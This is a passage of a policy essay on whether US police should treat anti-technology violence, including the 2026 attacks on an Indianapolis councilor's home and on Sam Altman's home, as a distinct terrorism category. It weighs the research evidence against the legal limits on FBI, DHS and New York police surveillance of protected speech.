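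*The San Francisco Standard* reported one case in which Anthropic told the police that a man had informed Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." Any company would want to report that, and nothing in Boguslaw's account identifies the man as an activist. The man told the *Standard* that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. There are decent privacy reasons for a rule against handing over users' conversations on request, but the police had only the company's conclusion and could not judge whether the man had made a threat or was joking.

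## What the record of anti-technology violence shows

The case for treating hostility to technology as a terrorist threat in the United States rests mostly on two attacks in April 2026. They took place four days and about 2,000 miles apart, and neither injured anyone. Police have a suspect in only one, and the best evidence of motive in the other is a three-word note.

### The shots at Ron Gibson's house

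Shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday 6 April, someone fired at the front door of Ron Gibson, a Democratic member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, who was at home with his eight-year-old son. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers." Most accounts give 13 shots, but Gibson put the number at 15 or more, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. Bullets went through the door and landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays.

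Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood in Gibson's district. Residents had protested the plan for months, according to Wu's Washington Post report, *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’*. A lead facility had already polluted the area, and local organizers feared more pollution. Gibson supported the project, which he said would use land that had sat vacant for years.

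The note and the timing make the data center by far the most likely motive, but they are very little evidence of the shooter's wider beliefs. The police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident," and the FBI joined the investigation. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported on 24 October, more than six months after the shooting, that no one had been arrested.

The project's opponents have mostly turned to elections. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned in April that Gibson and other councilors who went against their constituents on data centers could expect a fight at election time, and that the issue is now driving campaigns against incumbents. The organizers were talking about votes, but a hurried analyst might see a threat in a warning to "expect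 a fight," particularly in the month of the shooting.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, carrying kerosene. Exame reports that he hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Moreno-Gama was 20 and came from Spring, a Houston suburb, where he attended community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria.

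There is much more evidence of motive here than in Indianapolis. Moreno-Gama was carrying a document titled *Your Last Warning*, which warned of humanity's "impending extinction," advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He allegedly wrote that if he was going to tell others to kill, he had to "lead by example." The extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams (2026) writes in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that before the attack he had told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race.

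His lawyer, Diamond Ward, instead attributes his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm," and says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His parents say he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. The two explanations are compatible, since a man in a crisis may still choose his target for political reasons. But if the illness proves severe, the case becomes weaker evidence that fear of AI makes people violent.

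California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, as well as attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. The penalties range from 19 years to life. On 13 April, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a federal complaint charging him with damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The firearm charge probably refers to the Molotov cocktail, since the statute's definition of "firearm" includes incendiary bombs, although some reports describe it as a gun charge.

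Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said his office would "treat this as an act of domestic terrorism," according to an Associated Press story that Newsmax ran as *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Neither federal count depends on calling the attack terrorism.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and the judge ordered a mental health evaluation. The state case had not reached a preliminary hearing by 8 July, when a judge set a date for one, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). By late October he had also pleaded not guilty to the federal explosives charge.

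His online record is a useful test of the monitoring that the Philadelphia bulletin relied on. PauseAI, which campaigns against advanced AI, said he had joined its forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous." PauseAI has an interest in distancing itself from him, but it gave a specific number that investigators can check. If the account is right, an analyst who had read all his messages would have found one doubtful remark in two years, from a man whose main fear most other forum members shared.

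### Other incidents in 2026

Discussions of anti-technology violence also include several later events, most of them less clearly connected to it. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge after someone allegedly fired a shot toward the same property. That offense involves careless handling of a gun, and nobody has shown that the two had any view on AI.

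In June, the FBI announced that it had disrupted a plot to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) lists the plot, after the two April attacks, as part of a trend it calls "accelerating." The link is an affidavit alleging that one suspect had been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group, which complained, among other things, that data centers were taking communities' water. This is very thin evidence of anti-technology violence, because the complaint was the group's and the alleged target was a sporting event attended by the president. Without this plot, Abrams's trend consists of two attacks in one week.

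Vandalism is far more common. By early September, people had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's license-plate cameras, according to Exame's account of a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In Michigan and Texas, members of white supremacist groups have put up banners and stickers that combine opposition to data centers with antisemitic messages. They seem to be using a popular local cause to find recruits, which is worrying for campaigners as well as police.

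### The CSIS count

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), a CSIS study released on 22 October, is the most careful published attempt to decide whether these incidents are something new. According to Exame, McCabe defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and who want to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider public. Both April attacks meet this definition, but the destruction of the 240 cameras does not, because smashing a camera is not an attempt to kill anyone.

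The definition may be stricter than the one CSIS has used before. A study of left-wing terrorism from CSIS (2025) covered the "deliberate use or threat of premeditated violence" that had political goals and a broad psychological impact. It included threats and did not mention an intention to kill. Exame's version is a paraphrase in Portuguese, so the difference could partly come from the translation.

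McCabe's inclusion of the Altman case is easy to defend if the allegations are true. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama traveled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. Intent is harder to judge in the Indianapolis case, because a person who fires 13 times into an occupied house at night may want to kill the people inside or to terrify them, and this shooter cannot be asked which. The difference doesn't matter under federal law, which requires only an act dangerous to human life, and shooting through a family's front door clearly meets that requirement.

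McCabe found no link between the attackers, no organization directing them and no campaign by individuals inspiring each other. He concludes that terrorism motivated by opposition to AI is possible but that the two attacks do not amount to a new wave.

The small scale of the violence supports his view. The 2025 CSIS dataset lists 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between January 1994 and early July 2025, or about 24 a year. Two attacks would add little to an ordinary year's total, even allowing for the different definitions. They also look small beside the worst attack of 2025, in which a man linked to Islamic State drove into a New Orleans crowd on New Year's Day and killed 14 people, according to *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism.

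If McCabe's count is complete, there were no attacks like these between 10 April and 22 October. If such attacks happen at random, the chance of a gap that long is about 1 in 600 at an average of one attack a month, and about 1 in 3 at an average of two a year. The gap is therefore strong evidence against frequent attacks, but it hardly counts against occasional ones, which a police department should probably expect.

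### How a cause turns violent

McCabe also uses history to explain how new terrorist causes arise. The first condition is that people come to believe peaceful methods cannot work. His example is the struggle against apartheid in South Africa. After the police shot demonstrators at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress (ANC), some ANC members decided that peaceful politics had become impossible. In 1961 they formed an armed wing, which began sabotaging government buildings and infrastructure.

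Small radical groups, including online ones, can then push their members further, since someone who wants the group's approval may earn it with an extreme act. The third part of the account is imitation, because an attack becomes much more dangerous if others copy its method and choice of target.

Opponents of AI are in a very different position from the African National Congress because they can win through ordinary politics. Opponents of data centers have made unusually fast progress this way in 2026. Maine's House of Representatives voted in April to block most data centers until November 2027, and in June Abrams counted 14 states considering moratoriums. But in Martindale-Brightwood, months of protest had just failed when someone shot at Gibson's house. Limits on data centers would also do little to reassure someone who expects AI to end humanity within a few years.

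McCabe adds that people oppose AI for very different reasons. Some object to military uses or surveillance, others to job losses or the water that data centers consume, and others fear human extinction. This variety makes it harder for a single violent movement to form, though existing extremists can pick whichever complaint suits them. He also points out that resistance to technology need not end in terrorism. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, broke machines over jobs and pay, and the antinuclear movement of the Cold War stayed mostly peaceful.

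For McCabe, warning signs would include coordination between attackers, copied methods, open support for violence in extremist communities, and a spreading belief that protests and elections cannot stop the technology. The first three are much better indicators than Philadelphia's boycotts and complaints about electricity bills. The fourth is harder to use, because many harmless people think voting is useless. It may help a researcher judge the mood of a movement, but it would be a poor reason for an officer to take an interest in anyone.

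### The theory of AI and grievance

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, published a broader theory in April 2026. He argues that researchers have concentrated on how terrorists might use AI and neglected how AI might give people reasons to become terrorists. As Abrams summarizes it, the theory identifies three sources of grievance: changes to the economic order, changes to state and institutional power, and damage to social and personal life. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

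1. AI harms people or seems likely to. A company replaces a worker with software, for example, or an algorithm denies someone a benefit.
2. The victim cannot find anyone who made the decision, because responsibility is spread over programmers, managers and officials. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the "accountability gap."
3. Technology changes faster than courts, regulators and legislatures can respond. This is the "tempo problem," and it leads people to conclude that complaining is pointless.
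4. Their anger moves to someone or something they can see, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a building.
5. A very small number of them attack it.

The fourth step is the most useful to police, because it suggests who might need protection. A councilor who votes for a data center usually has no bodyguard, and anyone can find his address. The theory also implies that guarding one target may lead attackers to choose another. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* makes this point about power substations, transmission lines and contractors, which are harder to protect than the data center itself.

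The accountability gap fits the April attacks less well than it first appears. Gibson had publicly backed the project, so its opponents knew whom to blame. Altman runs one of the companies that build the technology Moreno-Gama feared. If the allegations are right, Moreno-Gama chose someone with a great deal of responsibility for that technology rather than a substitute. An older and simpler theory, that people attack those they hold responsible for something they hate, could describe both cases just as well.

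The larger problem with the theory is that hundreds of millions of people live with the conditions in its first three steps, and almost none of them will ever attack anyone. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this. He treats grievance as leading to violence only in combination with other causes, and he does not try to predict when or how often attacks will happen. A police analyst therefore cannot use the theory as evidence that attacks are likely in Philadelphia.

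### What online narratives can show

Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published on 9 November 2026 by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, examines the same problem in online speech. It distinguishes two kinds of violent anti-technology extremism. In the first, the whole aim is to destroy technology, either all of industry or only AI. In the second, people with a different goal, such as a racially pure society, adopt hostility to technology because it helps their cause. The white supremacists' stickers about data centers belong to the second kind.

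She argues from what she calls "exemplar cases." This is a reasonable way to show that a type of content exists and how extremists use it. But examples chosen to illustrate an argument cannot show how common the content is, or what proportion of the people who see it become violent. She appropriately concludes only that such content may create an opening for radicalization.

Abrams also cites a survey that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence among U.S. adults." This is more systematic evidence than a set of examples, but almost no one who tells a pollster that violence is sometimes justified goes on to commit it. Anxious or distrustful people may be more inclined both to fear technology and to approve of violence, without one causing the other. Surveys can also exaggerate support for violence because some respondents click through the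 questions without reading them.

In her July article, Abrams blames apocalyptic language for part of the danger, including warnings from the heads of AI companies. Someone who believes such warnings might feel that he has to act, and Moreno-Gama's writings fit that pattern. But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. If belief in an approaching catastrophe were enough to make people attack, the country would have had an enormous number of attackers long before AI. Her remedy also has a practical problem, because a scientist who thinks AI could kill everyone can hardly keep quiet on the chance that one reader in ten million will turn violent.

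Analysts can learn more from online speech when it goes beyond opinion. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that they look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama had a list of addresses, traveled from Texas to San Francisco and carried fuel. Each of these would have been alarming regardless of his views on AI.

### Older attacks on technology

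The deadliest American example is still Ted Kaczynski. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted 16 bombs, killing three people and injuring 23. His targets included computer scientists, geneticists and people connected with airlines. He worked alone in a cabin in Montana and belonged to no movement, so police could have monitored environmental protests throughout those years without encountering him.

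In 2020, a false theory that 5G signals were connected to Covid-19 spread quickly online, and people damaged or destroyed about 90 phone masts in Britain, mostly that spring. Unlike Kaczynski's bombings, the arson involved many people over a short time, took little planning and killed nobody. Online monitoring would have been much more useful here than against Kaczynski, because the attackers were imitating each other in public.

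Other groups fall between these two. In Mexico, Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (roughly "individuals tending toward the wild") began sending bombs to nanotechnology researchers in 2011. In Germany, the group Vulkangruppe stopped production at a Tesla factory in 2024 by cutting its power. In the United States, activists have immobilized self-driving taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes American opposition to autonomous systems before April as sporadic and largely symbolic.

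American eco-radicals, who protested and burned down buildings, were most active in the 1990s. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* attributes much of their decline to the government's crackdown after September 2001, including an FBI operation that ran from 2004 to 2008. This is some evidence that enforcement doesn't always make a movement more violent. But the FBI was pursuing people suspected of setting fires in that operation, so it is weak evidence about the effects of police monitoring people who attend budget meetings.

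Kaczynski and the people who burned phone masts both fit under "anti-tech," but they would require very different police work. Kaczynski was a patient killer, and agents eventually caught him because his brother recognized his writing. The mast burners were vandals, and stopping them mostly required better cameras and fewer false stories about the virus. An analyst who puts them in the same category still has to separate them before deciding how to respond.

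### Whether police need a separate category

Supporters of a separate category fear that the existing ones put similar attacks under different labels, and the 2026 record partly supports this concern. The table shows where four incidents from that year might fall in the federal scheme. The last column is an informed guess, because no agency has published its own classification of them.

| Incident | Evidence of a link to technology | Likely federal category |
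|---|---|---|
| Shots at Gibson's house | The note on the doorstep | Unclear without a suspect |
| Attack on Altman's home | Writings about AI and a list of executives | The residual category |
| Alleged White House plot | One suspect's contact with a group that complained about data centers | Anti-government or anti-authority |
| Destruction of Flock cameras | The choice of target | Anti-government, or none, since it is mostly property damage |

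Someone who read only the files on anti-government extremism would see at most two of these incidents. The Counter Extremism Project worries that analysts will miss scattered attackers with no organization for this reason. The Soufan Center (2025) predicted in November, before either attack, that violence against AI would not be "ideologically uniform or clear-cut" and would mix personal grievances with various ideologies. So far the prediction looks accurate. Abrams goes further and argues that AI is turning hostility to technology into a worldview that can produce violence by itself. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama is the best evidence for this, since he seems to have reached his conclusions without anarchism or white supremacy.

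But one man's case is weak support for a category, and the other incidents support it less. The Indianapolis shooter may have cared only about one building, and the alleged White House plotters had a different aim. If the motives are as mixed as the Soufan Center expected, a single label will make them seem more unified than the evidence supports.

A new target does not necessarily require a new category. In its review of 2025, ISD coded three attacks or plots against federal immigration enforcement as anti-government incidents, and researchers can still find them. Analysts could handle attacks on data centers the same way, recording the target, the grievance and the strength of the evidence for each attack. This would let them spot patterns across categories without creating a new category of extremist. Mistakes would also be easier to correct, because analysts could change one entry about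 a motive instead of having to convince several hundred police departments that a reported movement does not exist.

Opponents of the category also argue that existing law is enough. The charges against Moreno-Gama confirm that it is enough to punish attackers, but supporters of the category mostly want to prevent attacks.

The label probably would not have prevented either attack. Moreno-Gama's parents say he had never hurt anyone, and the messages that PauseAI described would not have justified an investigation. In Indianapolis, if the police had been warned that officials elsewhere were receiving threats over data centers, they might have parked a car outside Gibson's house in the week of the vote. But that warning would have concerned a vote, a councilor and a history of threats, so it would have been just as useful in a dispute over a landfill.

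Veilleux-Lepage shares Lubrano's view that critics of technology are not extremists. In The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, both men said this applies to people who organize against data centers or call for AI regulation. Their view is especially credible because they take the violence seriously and have no obvious reason to play it down. Lubrano said that people harmed by progress "have all the rights to be involved in shaping it," and that listening to them could reduce extremism.

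Veilleux-Lepage said technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists, and he thought many in the industry had reacted wrongly to New York State's temporary moratorium on data centers. If officials adopted the executives' view, they would have a reason to refuse any demand that a violent person had also made. A gunman with a written demand could then discredit months of lawful campaigning by his neighbors, which the residents of Martindale-Brightwood have good reason to fear.

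## What the law lets agencies do with the label

When an analyst calls someone an "anti-tech violent extremist," that person's legal position stays the same, but officials may act differently. Without review by a judge, a police captain who has read the label may send more patrols past a data center, a fusion center may pass a name to a neighboring state, and an FBI agent may spend a day on a tip that would otherwise have got ten minutes.

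The label has little effect on sentencing. Federal guidelines sharply increase the sentence for an offense intended to promote a "federal crime of terrorism," a category that includes some kinds of arson. But a judge has to find that the crime was meant to influence a government or retaliate against it, and an analyst's use of the label is not evidence of that. Someone who burned a data center to frighten a county board might qualify for the increase, while someone who only wanted to frighten the owner probably would not.

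### The FBI's three levels of inquiry

The FBI can look into a person at three levels. Each higher level requires more facts and allows more intrusive methods. The table draws on GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), an audit of the lowest level, and the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* (2008).

| Level | Facts the FBI needs | Methods it may use |
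|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorized purpose and a clear objective, but no particular facts | Public records, online searches, other agencies' files, interviews, informants, and physical surveillance that needs no court order |
| Preliminary investigation | Any allegation or information that points to a possible federal crime or national security threat | All of the above, plus undercover operations and polygraphs, but no search warrants or wiretaps |
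| Full investigation | An "articulable, factual basis" that reasonably indicates a crime or threat | Any lawful method, including search warrants and wiretaps that a court approves |

An FBI agent who has only a label can open only an assessment. The agent needs a purpose, such as preventing terrorism, and an objective, such as finding out whether a man who posts about data centers plans to attack one, but doesn't need any facts suggesting that he does. The agent may then read the man's public posts, search government files, follow him in the street and ask an informant about him. The FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* forbids assessments based on "arbitrary or groundless speculation," but a fusion center bulletin would usually be enough to show that an assessment has a basis.

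The FBI does not need a suspect to open what it calls a Type III assessment. Agents use these assessments to look for potential threats in their office's area, or for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. For example, they could examine whether extremists could attack the data centers around Philadelphia, and the Philadelphia bulletin would be a natural reason to do so. The assessment can last as long as its purpose requires.

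The FBI needs some sign of a crime to open a preliminary investigation. The image-board thread in the Philadelphia bulletin, in which users discussed explosives and how to avoid getting caught, would probably meet this test. The comments about the proposed data center near Berwick might qualify too, because the FBI can also open an investigation when it has information that a property may be a target. The meme about being "morally obligated to sabotage" data centers would not qualify unless agents knew something else about the person who posted it. The list of names and addresses that Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly carried would have been more than enough for a full investigation if anyone had seen it in time.

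The FBI can also open an "enterprise investigation" of a whole group if facts reasonably indicate that the group may be planning or supporting domestic terrorism, or may be pursuing political goals through force and federal crimes. Having a violent former member does not meet that test, so one man's 34 messages on PauseAI's forum would not justify an enterprise investigation of PauseAI. For an assessment of such a group, a lawyer would have to review it and a senior official would have to approve it, because the FBI treats inquiries into political organizations, journalists and some others as "sensitive investigative matters."

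According to GAO, the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 to 2024, or roughly 18,000 a year. About 14 percent of those that concerned particular people, groups or activities became investigations.

That low conversion rate could mean that agents bother too many innocent people, that they let some guilty ones go, or both. The Intercept's *Based on a Vague Tip, the Feds Can Surveil Anyone* (2017) recounts civil liberties groups' complaint that the standard for opening an assessment is so low that the FBI collects and keeps large amounts of information on people who turn out to be harmless. The FBI replies that an assessment is a quick, common-sense way to check a tip, and that agents usually close weak ones soon after opening them. But the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2020 that weaknesses in the FBI's assessments may have kept it from fully investigating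 several people who later carried out attacks.

It is also hard to know how often agents break the rules. The FBI relies on its staff to report their own violations and acknowledges that this probably undercounts them. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office about once every four years, but GAO found that the FBI did not share lessons from these audits across field offices. The FBI agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

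### What "solely" rules out

The main protection for critics of AI is a sentence in the Attorney General's guidelines. The guidelines do not authorize investigating Americans, or collecting or keeping information on them, "solely for the purpose of monitoring activities protected by the First Amendment." An agent therefore may not open a file on someone just to track their speeches against a data center.

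An older set of guidelines, excerpted in Justia's *General Principles*, said that FBI investigations should not be "based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment." Under that rule, an agent whose only evidence was a speech should not have investigated, whatever the purpose. The newer rule concerns the purpose of an investigation rather than the evidence for it, so the same agent can defend the investigation as an effort to prevent arson. The FBI's guide keeps a version of the older rule for assessments, so both limits apply to them.

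Even together, the two limits are easy to satisfy, because almost any second reason is enough. Suppose the woman has spoken against the data center at three meetings and has also photographed its fence. The agent has read in a bulletin that extremists may be scouting data centers. The inquiry now rests on her speeches, her photographs and the bulletin, so it does not rest solely on speech. The agent would probably have ignored the photographs if she had no opinion about the data center, but the rule allows her opinion to be the deciding reason as long as it is not the only one. The label makes the limits even easier to satisfy, because it gives agencies a purpose, "preventing anti-tech violent extremism," for monitoring people who dislike technology.

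A stricter rule could allow an inquiry only if the agent would have opened it without the protected speech. That would protect the woman with the camera, but it would also sometimes keep agents from acting on relevant evidence. People who plan political violence often explain their reasons beforehand, and much of what they write is lawful. An agent who finds that a man has bought fuel and a bus ticket to San Francisco should be able to consider that he also thinks AI executives deserve to die. Courts let prosecutors use a defendant's words as evidence of motive for the same reason.

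### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or that person expressly allows it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity." Law enforcement agencies can exempt their files from much of the Act, but not from this rule.

The law enforcement exception is a weak point because an assessment is an authorized law enforcement activity. Courts disagree about whether an agency may keep the record after that activity ends. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ordered the FBI to delete a threat assessment it had written in 2004 about the website Antiwar.com, because the assessment no longer served any ongoing law enforcement activity. In 1996, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had allowed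 an agency to keep a record that was pertinent when the agency made it. A resident whose speeches ended up in a closed assessment would therefore have a much better chance of getting them deleted in California than in Washington, D.C.

The Privacy Act's rule does not bind state or local police, so it did not apply when the Philadelphia center described boycotts and complaints about electricity bills. It would apply to a federal agency that received the bulletin and kept the names of particular protesters. Even a federal agency might not have broken the rule by writing the bulletin's quoted passages, because the rule covers records about individuals and the passages mostly describe groups and anonymous posts. A warning about "opponents of data centers" can affect thousands of people without being a record about any of them.

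### The rules for DHS and the New York police

DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis has its own guidelines, dated January 2017, which also forbid staff to collect, keep or share information on Americans solely to monitor protected activity. Staff must reasonably believe that collecting the information supports one of the office's missions, and they generally have 180 days to decide whether they may keep information about an American permanently.

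The missions are broad, however, and include threats to critical infrastructure as well as terrorism, so an officer who copies a post about blowing up a server farm can easily cite a relevant mission. The officer would find it harder to justify copying a calendar of ordinary town halls. Unless someone had threatened a board member, the officer would have to argue that criticism of data centers tends to lead to attacks on them, which is much the same inference that the Philadelphia analysts made.

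New York's police work under a court settlement. Activists sued the department in 1971 over its surveillance of political groups, in a case known as *Handschu*, and the resulting guidelines have bound the department since 1985. A judge loosened them in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and the city agreed to tighten them again in 2017. The current version limits the Intelligence Bureau in several ways:

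- Before it opens a preliminary inquiry into political activity, it needs "articulable and factual information" about possible unlawful activity.
- It may use undercover officers and informants only when it cannot reasonably get the information in time by less intrusive means.
- Investigations have presumptive time limits, from 18 months for a preliminary inquiry to five years for one into a terrorist enterprise.
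- A civilian lawyer from outside the department sits on the committee that reviews investigations, and can report violations to the court.

This is stricter than the FBI's system, whose lowest level requires no facts, although New York officers can also check out a lead before they open an inquiry. But the settlement mostly restricts investigations. It also lets the department write general assessments of terrorism for planning, and the forecast about "anti-tech violent extremist activity" appears to be one. Officers may attend events open to the public to detect terrorism, on the same terms as anyone else, but they may keep what they learn only if it relates to potential unlawful activity. The analysts could therefore write their sentence about protests without any evidence against a protester, but that sentence would not be enough to let officers send someone undercover into a group that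 opposes AI.

The New York rules are also easier to enforce. By their own terms, the Attorney General's guidelines create no rights that anyone can enforce in court, whereas lawyers for the *Handschu* plaintiffs can ask the judge to enforce the New York rules. Even so, in 2016 the police department's inspector general found that more than half of the political investigations it reviewed had continued after their authorization expired.

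### Protest, jokes and threats

The First Amendment protects much violent language. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. It held that the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Under this test, the First Amendment clearly protects a book that tells its readers to destroy industrial society, but it may not protect a speaker who tells an angry crowd outside a data center to set it on fire now.

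Threats are a separate exception. A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit violence against a person or group, and it is punishable even if no attack is imminent and the speaker never planned one. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court added a requirement that the government show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware that others could regard the statement as threatening violence and made it anyway.

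Three statements show how this works.

"Stop this data center" is protected speech in any tone of voice, whether on a sign, in a petition or at a hearing. It remains protected if a violent person says the same thing the next day. Police may remove a speaker for refusing to give up the microphone when their time is up, but not for their opinion.

"Burn them all down," posted as a joke, is also very likely protected. It calls for no immediate act and names no victim, and the author probably does not expect anyone to take it seriously. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man said at a rally that if the Army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court called this political hyperbole. But joking is not always a defense. The man who reportedly told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" later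 said he was joking, but his words were more specific than Watts's. A jury would have to consider whether he knew someone might read them as a threat.

Officers can look at speech even when the law protects it from punishment. They may read the "burn them all down" post because it is public, and an FBI agent could probably open an assessment to find out whether the author is serious. If the account's history shows that the author was joking, the sensible result is to close the file.

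The third statement is "On Friday night I'm going to burn down the Elm Road data center with the guards inside." This is a true threat if the author is at least reckless about whether people will take it as a threat of violence. A federal statute also makes it a crime to threaten by phone or online to destroy a building with fire or explosives. The FBI would immediately have grounds for a full investigation and could ask a judge for a warrant, without needing to know what the author thinks about technology.

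A message that names a target and a date is alarming only if it also involves violence. "Everyone to the Elm Road data center on Friday night" names both, but it is an invitation to a protest.

### Why few people can sue over surveillance

Someone who learns that police have been watching a campaign against a data center may not be able to challenge the surveillance in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the Army for collecting information about civilian protests, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. They argued that the program discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the activists had shown only discomfort about the program's existence, not a specific harm that they had suffered or were about to suffer.

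The Philadelphia bulletin fits *Laird* closely because it draws on public material and nobody has reported that it led to an arrest, a lost job or a visit from the police. A member of the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance who sued because the bulletin had led her to stop posting would probably lose. She would have a much stronger case if her employer had fired her after officers called, or if she could show that police had singled out her group for its views. Secrecy also makes it harder to sue, since most people never find out that an agency has a file on them.

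Criminal defendants have a better chance of learning what happened because their lawyers can demand evidence, but they still struggle to turn that evidence into a defense. To prove selective prosecution, for example, a protester would usually have to show that prosecutors did not charge people with different politics who had done much the same thing.

### What NSPM-7 adds

President Trump signed NSPM-7 on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum's purpose, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025), is to "investigate, disrupt, and dismantle all stages of organized political violence." It creates no crime and directs agencies to act consistently with existing law. It cannot override the Privacy Act or *Brandenburg*.

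The most controversial passage in the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) is about belief. President Trump asserts that political violence comes from organized campaigns that share an "anti-fascist" cause. Among the beliefs that he says drive the violence are "anti-capitalism," opposition to America and to Christianity, a wish to overthrow the government, "extremism on migration, race, and gender," and hostility to people with traditional views on family, religion and morality.

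Taken alone, the passage describes the motives of people who have already turned violent, and defenders can fairly point out that it does not direct anyone to investigate a peaceful anti-capitalist. But a later clause directs the Attorney General to identify "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" common to the organizations behind such acts, in order to find and prevent *potential* violence. That turns a description of past attackers' motives into a guide for finding future attackers. Dislike of capitalism, like complaints about electricity bills, is a very poor guide because millions of Americans share it and almost none of them attack anyone.

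The memorandum's practical changes are mostly to priorities and funding. It puts the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which local officers work alongside federal agents, in charge of a national strategy, and directs them to investigate people who fund violent groups as well as those who commit the violence. It adds politically motivated trespass and civil disorder to the list of domestic terrorism priorities, although the federal definition of domestic terrorism requires danger to human life, which neither offense necessarily involves. It also makes domestic terrorism a priority for police grants, which gives a fusion center a reason to describe local problems as domestic terrorism. The trespasser at a data center, who would not count as a domestic violent extremist for climbing a fence, could now come under a terrorism priority if an officer decided that his motive was political.

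On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi gave prosecutors and law enforcement agencies more detailed orders in *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*. She directed the FBI to compile a list of groups "engaged in acts that may constitute domestic terrorism" and to update it every 30 days. The law firm Arnold & Porter considers this in effect a new process for designating domestic terrorists, though without the legal consequences of a statutory designation (*DOJ Issues Sweeping New Domestic Terrorism Directive*, 2025). A listed group would not automatically lose its bank account, as a foreign terrorist organization would, but a bank worried about the listing might still close it.

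The Philadelphia bulletin appears to have the same date as Bondi's memo. This is probably a coincidence, because a 13-page bulletin takes more than a few hours to write and none of the passages journalists have quoted from it cite NSPM-7.

### Whether either policy mentions technology

NSPM-7 does not mention technology, AI or data centers. Its closest term is "anti-capitalism," which could describe some opponents of large technology companies. One of the sources in the Philadelphia bulletin was a blog called Philly Anti-Capitalist, so an agent who wanted to connect the bulletin to NSPM-7 could easily do so.

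The counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 does not seem to include anti-tech extremism either. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (Beck, 2026) lists the strategy's three main threats as drug traffickers and transnational gangs, "legacy Islamist terrorists," and violent left-wing extremists. None of the section headings listed in SOF News' *U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy 2026* concerns technology, and press summaries of the strategy do not mention data centers as a concern. Arnold & Porter's *America First Counterterrorism* (2026) notes that the government promises to use all constitutional means to "map" the left-wing groups and identify their members.

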